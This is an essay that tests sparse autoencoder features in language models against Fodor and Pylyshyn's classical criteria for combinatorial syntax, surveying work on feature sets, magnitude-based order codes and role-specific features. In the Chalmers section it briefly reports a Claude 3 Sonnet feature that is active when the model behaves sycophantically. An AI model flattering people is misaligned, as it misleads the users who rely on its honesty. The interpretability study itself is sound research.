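# Whether sparse dictionary features have the combinatorial syntax of classical symbols

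## Classical symbols and sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to describe the internal state of a language model. The model holds that state as long lists of numbers, which a human reader cannot interpret directly. The autoencoder describes each list as a few active items, called features, from a very large vocabulary, and gives the strength of each. Many features are recognisable, such as a famous bridge, a legal term or a kind of apostrophe.

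Such an inventory may still not amount to anything like a sentence. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same three words but describe different situations, so anyone who understands both has to keep track of more than which words occurred. This point divided cognitive scientists in the 1980s. Classicists modelled thought as the manipulation of structured symbols, much as in logic or a computer program, while connectionists modelled it with networks of simple units that pass activation to one another, the predecessors of today's language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued the classical side in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. The paper set out what a system needs for its representations to have a combinatorial syntax, in which the arrangement of the parts matters as well as their presence. The same test applies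 to the sparse features developed for language models some thirty-five years later.

### What Fodor and Pylyshyn required

Fodor and Pylyshyn put one condition on a classical system's representations and another on its processes. The representations are either atomic, with no meaningful parts, or complex, with constituents that may themselves be atomic or complex. The meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its constituents and on how they fit together, which is called compositional semantics. The processes transform representations according to their form. The standard example is an operation that takes any expression of the form P&Q and produces P. It only has to locate the main "&", so it turns (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F) into (A∨B∨C) as easily as it turns A&B into A.

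Two imaginary machines show how demanding this requirement is. Both infer A from A&B. One is a network in which exciting a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, it writes P. The expression "A&B" on the tape contains the expression "A", but no part of the network's "A&B" node means A. Only the node's label has parts, and the network would run in exactly the same way without the labels. Likewise, people or other language models name sparse features after training, so syntax in a feature's description is no evidence of syntax in the feature itself.

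Fodor and Pylyshyn meant literally that complex symbols have parts. The relation "part of" has to correspond to a physical relation in the system that helps cause the system's behaviour. That relation need not be nearness in space, since a conventional computer may store neighbouring symbols far apart in memory. A representation spread across thousands of units could therefore still have constituents. Being spread out is not enough to give it constituents, however, because its parts must also have meanings of their own.

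Fodor and Brian McLaughlin tightened the requirement in 1990 by adding that a classical constituent of an expression must occur whenever the expression does. The word "Mary" meets this condition in "John loves Mary", since nobody can write the sentence without writing the word. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes this clause and disputes that it belongs to the standard. On his reading, the two conditions of 1988 are enough, however a system satisfies them, and the explicit presence of the parts is a detail of implementation. The disagreement matters for vectors because one may be able to recover a part from a vector that does not contain it in any obvious sense.

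Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, points out that the standard does not require every mental symbol to be complex, or every faculty of the mind to contain complex symbols. A single complex symbol among many simple ones would not be enough, but nobody has set a minimum percentage. A dictionary with many stand-alone features could still meet the standard if its other features combined in the right way.

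### Why thought seemed to need it

One argument for the standard starts from productivity. People can understand indefinitely many sentences with finite brains. A finite stock of representations can make this possible only if they can be combined and the results can serve as parts of further combinations. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted the premise, citing sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that these sentences overload memory, and that other nested sentences are easy, such as those in the rhyme about the house that Jack built. But a determined opponent could still reject the idealisation to unlimited capacity, so they turned to an argument that doesn't need it.

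That argument rests on systematicity, the fact that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a huge phrase book, by contrast, might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Constituent structure explains why speakers never have this gap. If a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and "loves" is a transitive verb, then four sentences follow, including "John loves John". If each sentence were an atom, understanding "John loves the girl" would no more bring an understanding of "the girl loves John" than understanding "rabbit" brings an understanding of "tree".

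Fodor and Pylyshyn think the same goes for thoughts. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they argue that the best explanation is that the two mental representations have the same parts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) restates the argument with a three-place relation. A classical system that represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a,b,c) can by default also represent I(b,a,c), "Bill introduced Ann to Claire", and every other well-formed permutation.

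A connectionist could reply by building networks that have both nodes. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that this is possible but thought it missed the point, since nothing about such a network explains why the two abilities occur together. Lormand considers an insect-like creature with only four thoughts, about warm or cold food and warm or cold water. Evolution might have wired in all four, in which case no further explanation would be needed. People have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person, and innate wiring cannot plausibly cover them one by one. Correct behaviour on both sentences therefore doesn't show why a neural network has both abilities. Explaining that requires examining what the network uses to represent the sentences.

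Shared parts would still explain little if their meaning changed from one sentence to the next, so Fodor and Pylyshyn added a principle of compositionality: a word must make approximately the same contribution to every expression in which it occurs. Being a brown cow entails being brown only because "brown" means the same in both places. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but the inference fails if "slower than" changes meaning between the premises. Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledged exceptions. For example, the meaning of "kicked the bucket" can't be worked out from "kicked" and "bucket". The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) lists idioms among the exceptions they allowed, along with words whose meaning depends on context and words like "good", which picks out different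 qualities in a good book and a good fight. So odd behavior in a few combinations does not by itself mean that a feature fails the test.

### From a sentence to vectors

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model has one activation vector per token position. An activation vector is a list of numbers of fixed length, which is 512 in Pythia-70M, a small research model. Researchers often read this vector from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

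If a model takes "John loves Mary." as four tokens, each layer yields four vectors. The vector at "Mary" also carries information about earlier words, because attention lets a position draw on earlier positions. The vector at the full stop can draw on the whole sentence, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses it to represent the sentence. The sentence's arrangement could therefore be encoded in the row of vectors or within a single vector. The row preserves word order because each vector has a position in the text. The single vector is the harder case, because one list of numbers has to encode John, Mary, the loving and who loves whom.

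The individual entries of that list are poor candidates for constituents. A typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, and there is little reason to expect meanings to line up with single entries in the residual stream. Most work on the problem assumes that the meaningful units are directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries, and a vector can lie more or less far along it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a mountain, whose activation vector may lie far along directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak, and perhaps along one for the Matterhorn itself.

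This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its present popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues and part of its appeal to an older finding about word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Zhang and McCoy write it as a sum. If a state encodes the concepts C₁ to Cₙ, and concept Cᵢ has the vector cᵢ, then the state is

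$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

The weak form of the hypothesis holds that some of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form holds that all of them are. The strong form is false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including days of the week, which some language models represent in a circle. The weak form has a lot of support, but each result concerns a particular concept in a particular model and can depend on which concept the researchers choose. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the researchers used the categories "mine" and "yours" instead, because the network encoded the board position in those terms.

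### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

An SAE looks for such directions without being told what they stand for. It has an encoder, which measures how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original vector from those measurements. In Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the encoder computes the activation of feature i on a vector x as

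$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights and bᵢ a learned offset. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its activation:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The dictionary is the collection of all the directions. The active set is the set of features with non-zero activation on a given vector, without order or grouping.

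The SAE is trained to keep both the squared difference between x and x̂ and the total feature activation small, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Penalizing total activation produces sparsity, so only a few features are on at once. The dictionary is also overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the vector has entries, usually many more. A space with 512 dimensions can contain only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which causes some interference between features.

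For example, a dictionary for vectors with two entries might contain three directions of length one, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times (1, 0) plus 1.6 times (0, 1), for a total activation of 2.8. It also equals 2 times the diagonal, for a total of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, but training favours the diagonal because it penalises total activation. So when two things often occur together, training tends to push an SAE towards using one feature for the pair, and a feature that looks atomic may stand for something a grammarian would call complex. Newer designs control sparsity differently. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of features per vector, but using a single feature for a common pair still leaves room for another feature.

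Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, which is less than one in 100,000 for the largest dictionary. One feature in that dictionary responds to mentions and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Increasing the feature's activation steers the model's output towards the bridge.

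*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature in a Pythia model that responds mainly to apostrophes and, more weakly, to other punctuation. Removing it from the residual stream reduced the prediction of "s" most, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to continue words like "let's". The SAE divided even this simple symbol by context, with another apostrophe feature for cases like "we'll" and a third for cases like "don't".

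These inventories are incomplete. The reconstructions for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and in the largest dictionary about 65 per cent of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies and describe two further problems with SAEs. In splitting, several features share one concept. In absorption, a specialised feature represents information that a general feature would otherwise represent. A feature for lions, for example, might carry the information "animal" while the animal feature stays off. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information, which matters when a search for a constituent fails.

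A feature is a learned direction, and the concept people attach to it is a hypothesis. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish whether a description predicts when the feature fires from whether the model uses the feature in its own computation. Causal interventions, which edit activations during a run, help answer the second question. A careful edit changes the chosen feature and preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct; otherwise the experiment also tests the reconstruction error. Even a careful edit can mislead. The survey discusses a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the model's answer through a pathway that is dormant in normal operation, so the result did not show how the model ordinarily arrives at its answer.

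### What to ask of a dictionary

Whether features have a syntax is a question about the data a model works on. It is easy to confuse with the separate question of whether the model's processing follows rules. A classical machine may have its program wired in, with no rules written down, but according to Fodor and Pylyshyn, the data the program works on must be explicit. A classical parser, for example, must contain a description of each sentence's structure, but it need not contain a statement of the grammar. Good performance on grammatical tests therefore may not settle what a model's representations are like.

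Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. Tests on unfamiliar inputs can show whether a network's operations respect structure, but studying its representations requires access to its internals. Their own tests are behavioural. They re-ran a network that two other researchers had trained on small artificial grammars. On its worst episode, it confused an operation meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice" and got 41 per cent of the queries right. This is a failure of structure-sensitive processing, but it does not show what the network's internal states contained. SAEs offer a way to examine such states. The condition on processes still matters, though, because an arrangement that nothing later in the model responds to would not count as the model's own syntax.

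Applied to sparse features, the classical standard comes down to five questions.

1. Constituents: when a vector represents that John loves Mary, is there a feature, or a group of features, that stands for Mary and is present whenever the whole is? On Aydede's more lenient reading, it is enough that the system's operations can get at Mary.
2. Roles: does the representation settle who loves and who is loved, and is the Mary who loves recognisably the same item as the Mary who is loved?
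3. Order: do the same items in a different sequence give a different representation? This is not quite the question about roles. "Mary is loved by John" reverses the names and keeps the roles, while a string of digits has an order and no subject or object. A plain sum of concept vectors comes out the same in any order, so the difference would have to come from somewhere else.
4. Recursion: can a complex representation serve as a part of a larger one of the same kind, as "John loves Mary" does in "Bill thinks that John loves Mary"?
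5. Stable contribution: does a feature add approximately the same meaning to every combination in which it takes part, with allowance for the odd idiom?

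## The view that a set of active features has no syntax

According to the most sceptical view, no experiment is needed to show that sparse features lack the combinatorial syntax of classical symbols, because a set of active features contains no information about how those features are combined.

### What a sum leaves out

The argument starts from the way the linear representation hypothesis builds a state out of concept vectors. Suppose a model represents "cats chase dogs" by adding one vector for each concept. To keep the arithmetic short, let these be (2, 0, 1) for cats, (0, 1, 1) for chasing and (1, 2, 0) for dogs. Then

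$$(2,0,1) + (0,1,1) + (1,2,0) = (3,3,2)$$

For "dogs chase cats" the model adds the same three vectors in reverse order and gets (3, 3, 2) again. Any later part of the model that works from this vector gets the same input for both sentences, so it can't respond to them differently. An SAE's encoder also computes every activation from the vector alone, so it produces the same active set for both sentences.

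An SAE can also lose an order that the model has kept. The model might have different vectors for the two sentences while the SAE activates the same three features for both. The difference would then be in the strengths of the features, or in the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest as a claim about active sets, and it extends to the model only if the model's own state is a plain sum.

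A set also loses repetition, because it cannot contain the same item twice. "Cats chase cats" yields the set {cats, chase}, which doesn't show that cats are both chasing and being chased. The sum does reflect the repetition, since the cats vector is added twice, but the doubled strength could equally mean that the text is more plainly about cats. Even a reliable count would not be enough, because "dogs chase dogs that chase cats" and "cats chase dogs that chase dogs" use every word the same number of times.

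A set of active features also doesn't show which property belongs to which object. A picture of a red square and a blue circle activates the features for red, square, blue and circle, and so does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. This problem is separate from word order, since neither picture has a first or second item. With ten shapes and ten colours, each used once, all 3,628,800 possible pairings give the same active set.

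Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this the "bag of features" model of a neural state. In their example, the model gives a duck perched on a capybara the same representation as a capybara perched on a duck. They accept that a sum of feature vectors is a good way to represent an unordered set. If the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of the state with one direction gives roughly the strength of that feature, whatever else is present. They doubt that networks represent only unordered sets, since most computer programs need richer data structures, and they survey mechanisms that could bind vectors into ordered structures. If networks use such mechanisms, a search for individually meaningful vectors could find the items but miss the relations between them.

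The same difficulty can arise within a single word. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give the company its own feature, which then has no parts, or it can turn on "star" and "coffee", which would also be on for a text that mentions a star and some coffee. *PolySAE* proposes a decoder that adds terms for interactions between features. This decoder can represent meanings that are more than the sum of their parts, but it still can't represent order. The product of the star and coffee activations is the same whichever comes first, and any decoder that works only from the activations must return the same vector for the same activations.

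### Fodor and Pylyshyn on sets of nodes

Fodor and Pylyshyn directed their version of the argument at a proposal that preserves more information than a bag of words. Some connectionists had suggested treating a complex symbol as a set of active units, with grammatical roles built into the units. "John loves Mary" would become {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}, which differs from the set for "Mary loves John".

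The suggestion was that subsets could serve as constituents. A set of three features has seven non-empty subsets. Five match constituents of the sentence: the three words, the phrase "loves Mary" and the whole sentence. The other two, {John-subject, Mary-object} and {John-subject, loves}, do not. Nothing in the set distinguishes the five from the two, so picking out the constituents relies on a grammar that the set doesn't contain.

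Longer sentences bring back the original problem. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates six features: John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients (those on the receiving end), loving, and hating. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same six, because the Mary-patient feature doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered making the features even more specific, but thought this would require an absurd number of them.

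They also warned against confusing the features that define a concept with the constituents of its representation, which is easy to do with sparse features. A connectionist might represent a cup by a set of smaller features, one of which stands for having a handle. Having a handle is part of what defines a cup, but this does not make the handle feature a constituent of the cup representation in the way that "Mary" is literally a part of the expression "John loves Mary". A language could have "cup" and "has a handle" as separate words, neither of which contains the other. Many sets of active features look like definitions of this kind. If the features for tallness, symmetry and peak are active at the word "mountain", they describe several aspects of one thing, and the model need not be representing anything with the structure of a sentence. A long list of active features is therefore not evidence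 of a complex expression.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also object that any collection of items is a possible list. English grammar excludes "loves John the", but an SAE's decoder will turn any combination of non-negative activations into a vector. Training makes some combinations common and others rare, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that learning which items tend to go together was no substitute for rules of combination. The active set for a combination may not even be the union of the sets for its parts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests whether it is, using artificial activations with known components.

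In their 1988 paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could have a combinatorial syntax, because one can build a Turing machine out of a network and give it a structured language to compute with. They denied that a system could have such a syntax while its representations were only nodes joined by causal links. Wattenberg and Viégas's summary, that the paper argues neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing directed relations, leaves out this distinction. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument counts against treating sets of active features as a syntax, but leaves open whether a language model has a syntax that can't be seen in those sets.

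### Concepts without propositions

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes two goals for studying a model's internals. Conceptual interpretability aims to identify the concepts the system is using, such as cat, plus or Golden Gate Bridge. Propositional interpretability aims to identify its propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the bridge is large, and an attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true.

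Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. It could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A feature for negation could distinguish these two, but the problem returns when there is more than one thing to negate. "Feed the cats but don't feed the dogs" and "feed the dogs but don't feed the cats" would activate the same features, including negation. Active concepts also don't determine the system's attitude. The concept of an earthquake is active whether the system believes that an earthquake has happened or has an earthquake as its goal.

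On his account, SAEs are much better at identifying concepts than propositions. Unlike probes, which are classifiers trained to detect one chosen item, SAEs can find features that nobody thought to look for. Running an SAE alongside a model would produce a log of the active features at every token, and perhaps a log of concepts. A log of concepts would require sorting the features, because some may not correspond to concepts the model has. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery.

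Chalmers allows that a few features may stand for whole propositions. One Claude feature seems to encode that a piece of code is unsafe. But he rules out a separate feature for every proposition. More plausibly, the model represents that Australia is hot by combining its representations of Australia and of being hot, and researchers need a way to detect the combination. He suggests adding probes that detect which concepts belong together, and thinks much work remains.

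The view that a set of active features has no syntax is about the dictionary as a tool, and it doesn't settle whether the model has a syntax. Chalmers holds that a system can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought. A mouse's map-like representation of places, for example, can be accurate or inaccurate without being structured like a sentence. A dictionary's features could therefore each express a proposition without having any combinatorial syntax. If the features express only concepts, the model may still have a syntax that the dictionary misses.

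### Order carried by strength

All of these arguments treat a feature as either on or off, but SAE activations are continuous, and a single number can carry a lot of information. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 when its word comes first, 1/2 when it comes second and 1/4 when it comes third, and the strengths add up if the word occurs more than once.

| Sentence | cats | chase | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
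| cats chase dogs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| dogs chase cats | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| cats chase cats | 1 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

The first two sentences activate the same features at different strengths, so their vectors differ. The code can also represent repetition, because the only way to get 1 1/4 from these values is 1 plus 1/4, which puts cats in first and third place. Equal strengths could also pair red with square and blue with circle. However, strength can no longer show how strongly a concept is present, and the tenth word gets only 1/512 of the weight of the first. An SAE that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features would tend to drop the late words.

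Some networks learn a code of roughly this kind. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single state vector. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them, so its final state vector had to contain the entire sequence. Networks with 48 or 64 units repeated at least 95 per cent of the sequences exactly.

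In these small networks, the gates that let new input into the state closed gradually, so the network stored each token at a smaller scale than the one before. A token kept the same direction wherever it occurred in the sequence. To produce the sequence, the network read off the largest token, received it back as input, removed it from the state and went on to the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network can reach each layer only after removing the one outside it.

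They tested the idea by editing the network's state. To replace the token in position j, they subtracted a vector for the old token and added one for the new, both multiplied by a scale learned for that position. With 64 units, the network produced the intended sequence 87 per cent of the time. Fixing the parameters that control how the scale changes with position reduced this to 21 per cent. Edits based on a separate region of the space for each position never worked, and edits based on regions for neighbouring pairs of tokens worked 1 per cent of the time.

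In networks with 512 or 1,024 units, edits to separate regions succeeded 91 and 100 per cent of the time, so these larger networks had a distinct place in the vector for each position and less need of a code based on magnitude. The onion edit also worked on them in about 95 per cent of cases. Its success alone therefore doesn't show that a network depends on magnitude, and the argument that the small networks do also relies on the failure of the alternatives. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the small networks use magnitude because they lack space. Giving every token its own direction in every position would take about 300 directions in a network with 64 dimensions. Language models also fit many features into few dimensions, but the study did not test transformers.

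Later work on real words found that magnitude was only part of the code. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied a recurrent network trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, one speech sound at a time. The network has to distinguish "gum" from "mug", which contains the same sounds in reverse. Each sound changed the network's state less at later positions, as the onion account predicts. But the direction of the change for a given sound also turned as the position advanced, until the directions for distant positions were close to perpendicular.

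Momeni and colleagues then compared edits that used only a changing scale (the "onion" scheme) with edits that used both shrinkage and rotation (the "spiral" scheme). When the edit was meant to turn a real word into an invented one, the spiral scheme succeeded 72 per cent of the time and the onion scheme 63 per cent. Most of the gain came from the fourth sound onwards, where the scales are too small to separate positions well. These results come from one network with one hidden layer. In recordings from the auditory cortex of people listening to speech, the change in response from one sound to the next also got smaller later in the word, but the data could not show whether any rotation took place.

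Transformers do not seem to encode position mainly in magnitude. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines five attention heads that write information about position into the state. The magnitude of what they write correlates only weakly with position (at most 0.31). Position instead follows a smooth curve through separate directions that carry almost no information about the token. An SAE might find features for "early" and "late" in those directions, which would work well for a vector that represents a single token. In a vector that pools several words, such features would recreate the problem of the red square, because "cats", "dogs", "first" and "third" would all be active and nothing would show which animal came first.

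### Whether a strength code would be a syntax

The classical standard allows strength to be the physical relation that encodes structure. The onion code in the small networks fits that standard in several ways: the tokens are present in the state, each keeps its direction from place to place, and changing the scale at which a token enters changes where the network produces it. The network can access only the strongest item, but such a limit doesn't rule out classical structure, since a Turing machine, a clear example of a classical machine, also has to move along its tape to reach a symbol.

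Nesting is harder. Fodor and Pylyshyn want the mapping from expressions to physical states to be recursive, so that the relation joining A to B in "A&B" is the same one that joins "A&B" to C in "(A&B)&C". Suppose a code joins two expressions P and Q by giving the first a scale of a and the second a scale of b:

$$[P\;Q] = aP + bQ$$

Applying this twice to four items gives

$$[[A\;B]\;[C\;D]] = a^2A + abB + baC + b^2D$$

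Since ab equals ba, B and C have the same strength, so the code is the same for "if A implies B, then C implies D" and "if A implies C, then B implies D". But if A, B and D are false and C is true, the first claim is false and the second is true. A separate scale for every place in every possible structure would distinguish the two claims, but it would abandon the requirement that the same relation apply at each level.

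Scaling each entry of the vector separately doesn't help, because the result is also the same in either order. Both the onion and the spiral edits work this way. Momeni and colleagues describe the two codes as compressed tensor product representations. A full tensor product representation multiplies every entry of a filler, such as a speech sound, by every entry of a role, such as a position, while these codes keep only the products of matching entries. Those products are enough for a short list like the sounds of a word, but a network that reused the same scales inside a larger expression would run into the clash between B and C.

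## The view that role-specific features supply the syntax

A large dictionary can have two features for cats, one for cats as the subject of a sentence and one for cats as the object, whereas the sceptical argument assumes a single feature for both roles. "Cats chase dogs" then activates {cats-as-subject, chase-as-verb, dogs-as-object}, and "dogs chase cats" activates {dogs-as-subject, chase-as-verb, cats-as-object}. The two sets differ, so we can tell who chases whom without looking at activation strengths. Repetition is no longer a problem either, because "cats chase cats" activates both cat features.

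The set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object} was an early example of this idea. Fodor and Pylyshyn credit it to Geoffrey Hinton, who wrote in 1987 of "role-specific descriptors" that each stand for an identity and a role together. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, put the proposal in terms of the linear representation hypothesis. The state is still a plain sum, but each vector e now stands for a word in a position:

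$$h = e(\text{cats-as-subject}) + e(\text{chase-as-verb}) + e(\text{dogs-as-object})$$

They think language models are unlikely to work this way, because a model would have to learn an independent vector for every combination of word and position. Still, the proposal requires nothing beyond an ordinary SAE, which can represent any sum of this kind.

### How a dictionary could acquire two features for cats

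One reason to expect role-specific features is that SAE training favours a single feature for things that often occur together, as with the diagonal direction in the earlier example. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a larger dictionary might have one feature for blue squares where a smaller one has to activate separate features for blue and square. Similarly, a single cats-as-subject feature is sparser than a feature for cats plus a feature for subjects. But training favours such combinations because they occur often, regardless of grammar. If cats often chase things, it equally favours a feature for "cats chase", which is not a constituent of the sentence.

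Wattenberg and Viégas derive a second reason from the way a network might store an ordered pair. Suppose it represents the pair (x, y) by leaving x as it is and multiplying y by a fixed matrix A:

$$z = x + Ay$$

Swapping x and y generally changes z, so the order survives. Now let x and y each be a sparse sum of the same m concept vectors v₁ to vₘ, with coefficients aᵢ and bᵢ that are 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Substituting these sums gives

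$$z = \sum_i a_i v_i + \sum_i b_i (A v_i)$$

If A is a random matrix and the vectors have many dimensions, each Avᵢ will probably be nearly perpendicular to all the original vectors. The data then look exactly like sparse sums of 2m unrelated directions. A dictionary-learning method has access only to z and is likely to find all 2m, so every concept appears twice, once for each position. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features.

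Four-entry vectors are enough to show the effect. Let cats be (1, 0, 0, 0) and dogs be (0, 1, 0, 0), and let A swap the first two entries with the last two. Cats followed by dogs gives (1, 0, 0, 1), and dogs followed by cats gives (0, 1, 1, 0). The first entry means cats in first place, and the third means cats in second place. The derivation assumes that each dictionary feature represents only one item. If the dictionary has room for m² features, the preference for combined features could produce one for each whole pair.

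Wattenberg and Viégas think something similar could easily happen in a transformer, since attention multiplies information from earlier tokens by a matrix and adds the result to the current one. They leave open whether it does, because real attention matrices are not random and each passes on only part of a vector. They also consider echo features a nuisance because they fill the catalogue with duplicates. The duplicates may affect the output differently, for example if the current word's toxicity affects the next word more than the previous word's does. Someone who wants features to supply a syntax would welcome such differences, because cats-as-subject and cats-as-object ought to have different effects.

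Real dictionaries do contain multiple features for one word. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists fifteen features with descriptions that mention the word "the", all from a single public SAE. But nobody has sorted those features by grammatical role, and they may differ in topic or context instead, like the separate apostrophe features for "let's" and "don't".

### A dictionary built from words and roles

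Zhang and McCoy tested role-specific features on six models. Their sentences all follow the template "the ___ will ___ the ___", as in "the carpenter will see the magician". The same 77 occupations serve as subjects and objects, and there are five verbs, which gives 29,645 sentences but only 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 word-role pairs. Three models (ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B) are embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. The other three are the language models Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, for which Zhang and McCoy used the final-layer vector at the full stop.

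Zhang and McCoy compared three kinds of SAE on these vectors. The top-k SAEs learned their features without labels. The supervised SAEs had 159 features, and an extra term in training pushed each one towards its assigned word and role. They computed the third kind by formula, without SAE training. They first fitted one vector for each word and one for each role, together with a rule for combining them (the tensor product, discussed under the next view), and then used these to calculate a detector for each of the 159 word-role pairs.

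The table shows the two measures they used, averaged over the six models, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. R² is the share of the variation between sentences that the reconstruction captures. Feature quality is the probability that a feature is more active on a random sentence containing its word in its role than on a random sentence without it, so 50 per cent is chance.

| SAE | R² | Feature quality |
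|---|---|---|
| Top-k, no labels | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 89% (73–98%) |
| Supervised | 0.98 (0.96–1.00) | 99% (97–100%) |
| Built by formula | 0.96 (0.92–0.99) | 99% (95–100%) |

The SAEs built by formula reconstruct the vectors almost as well as the trained ones, so a dictionary with one feature for each pairing of word and role can describe these sentences. The quality scores are weaker evidence that a feature is role-specific than they appear, because a feature that fired equally for actors in both roles would still score 99.4 per cent as a detector of actor-as-subject. Only one in 77 of the sentences without an actor as subject has an actor as object.

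Linear probes that Zhang and McCoy built from the same fitted vectors give better evidence that the features distinguish roles. The probes use essentially the same scores to choose the subject from the 77 nouns, and they chose correctly for 90 per cent of sentences in ModernBERT, 100 per cent in EmbeddingGemma and 99.7 per cent in Qwen3-8B. If the scores ignored roles, the two nouns in a sentence would tie, and the probes would be right about half the time.

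It is less clear whether the set of active features alone determines the arrangement. The formula doesn't limit a sentence to three active features. The detector for actor-as-subject measures how far the subject's vector points in the actor direction, so it can also fire weakly when the subject is a word with a similar vector, perhaps "director". Feature strengths seem to matter a good deal in the language models. When Zhang and McCoy treated each pair as either present or absent, their fitted sums captured only 64 to 74 per cent of the variation in those three models. The SAEs built from the same kind of fit captured 98 to 99 per cent, presumably because their features can take any positive strength. The top-k SAEs that Zhang and McCoy selected also kept more than three features per sentence, with the number ranging from 8 to 128.

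Because the template is fixed, the subject is always the first noun and the second word, so an actor-as-subject feature could just as well be an actor-as-second-word feature. A passive sentence such as "the magician will be seen by the carpenter" would separate the two, but the SAE experiments include no passive sentences and no sentences with two clauses.

### Names in two roles

Experiments on GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller language model, do separate a name's role from its position in the text. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers call the repeated name the subject and the other name the indirect object. Either name can come first, because the sentence can also begin "When John and Mary".

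Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary for this task by averaging activations. To get the feature for Mary as indirect object, they took the average activation over prompts in which Mary has that role and subtracted the average over all prompts. They did the same for each name as subject and for the two orders of the names. Three active features, one of each type, approximated an activation well.

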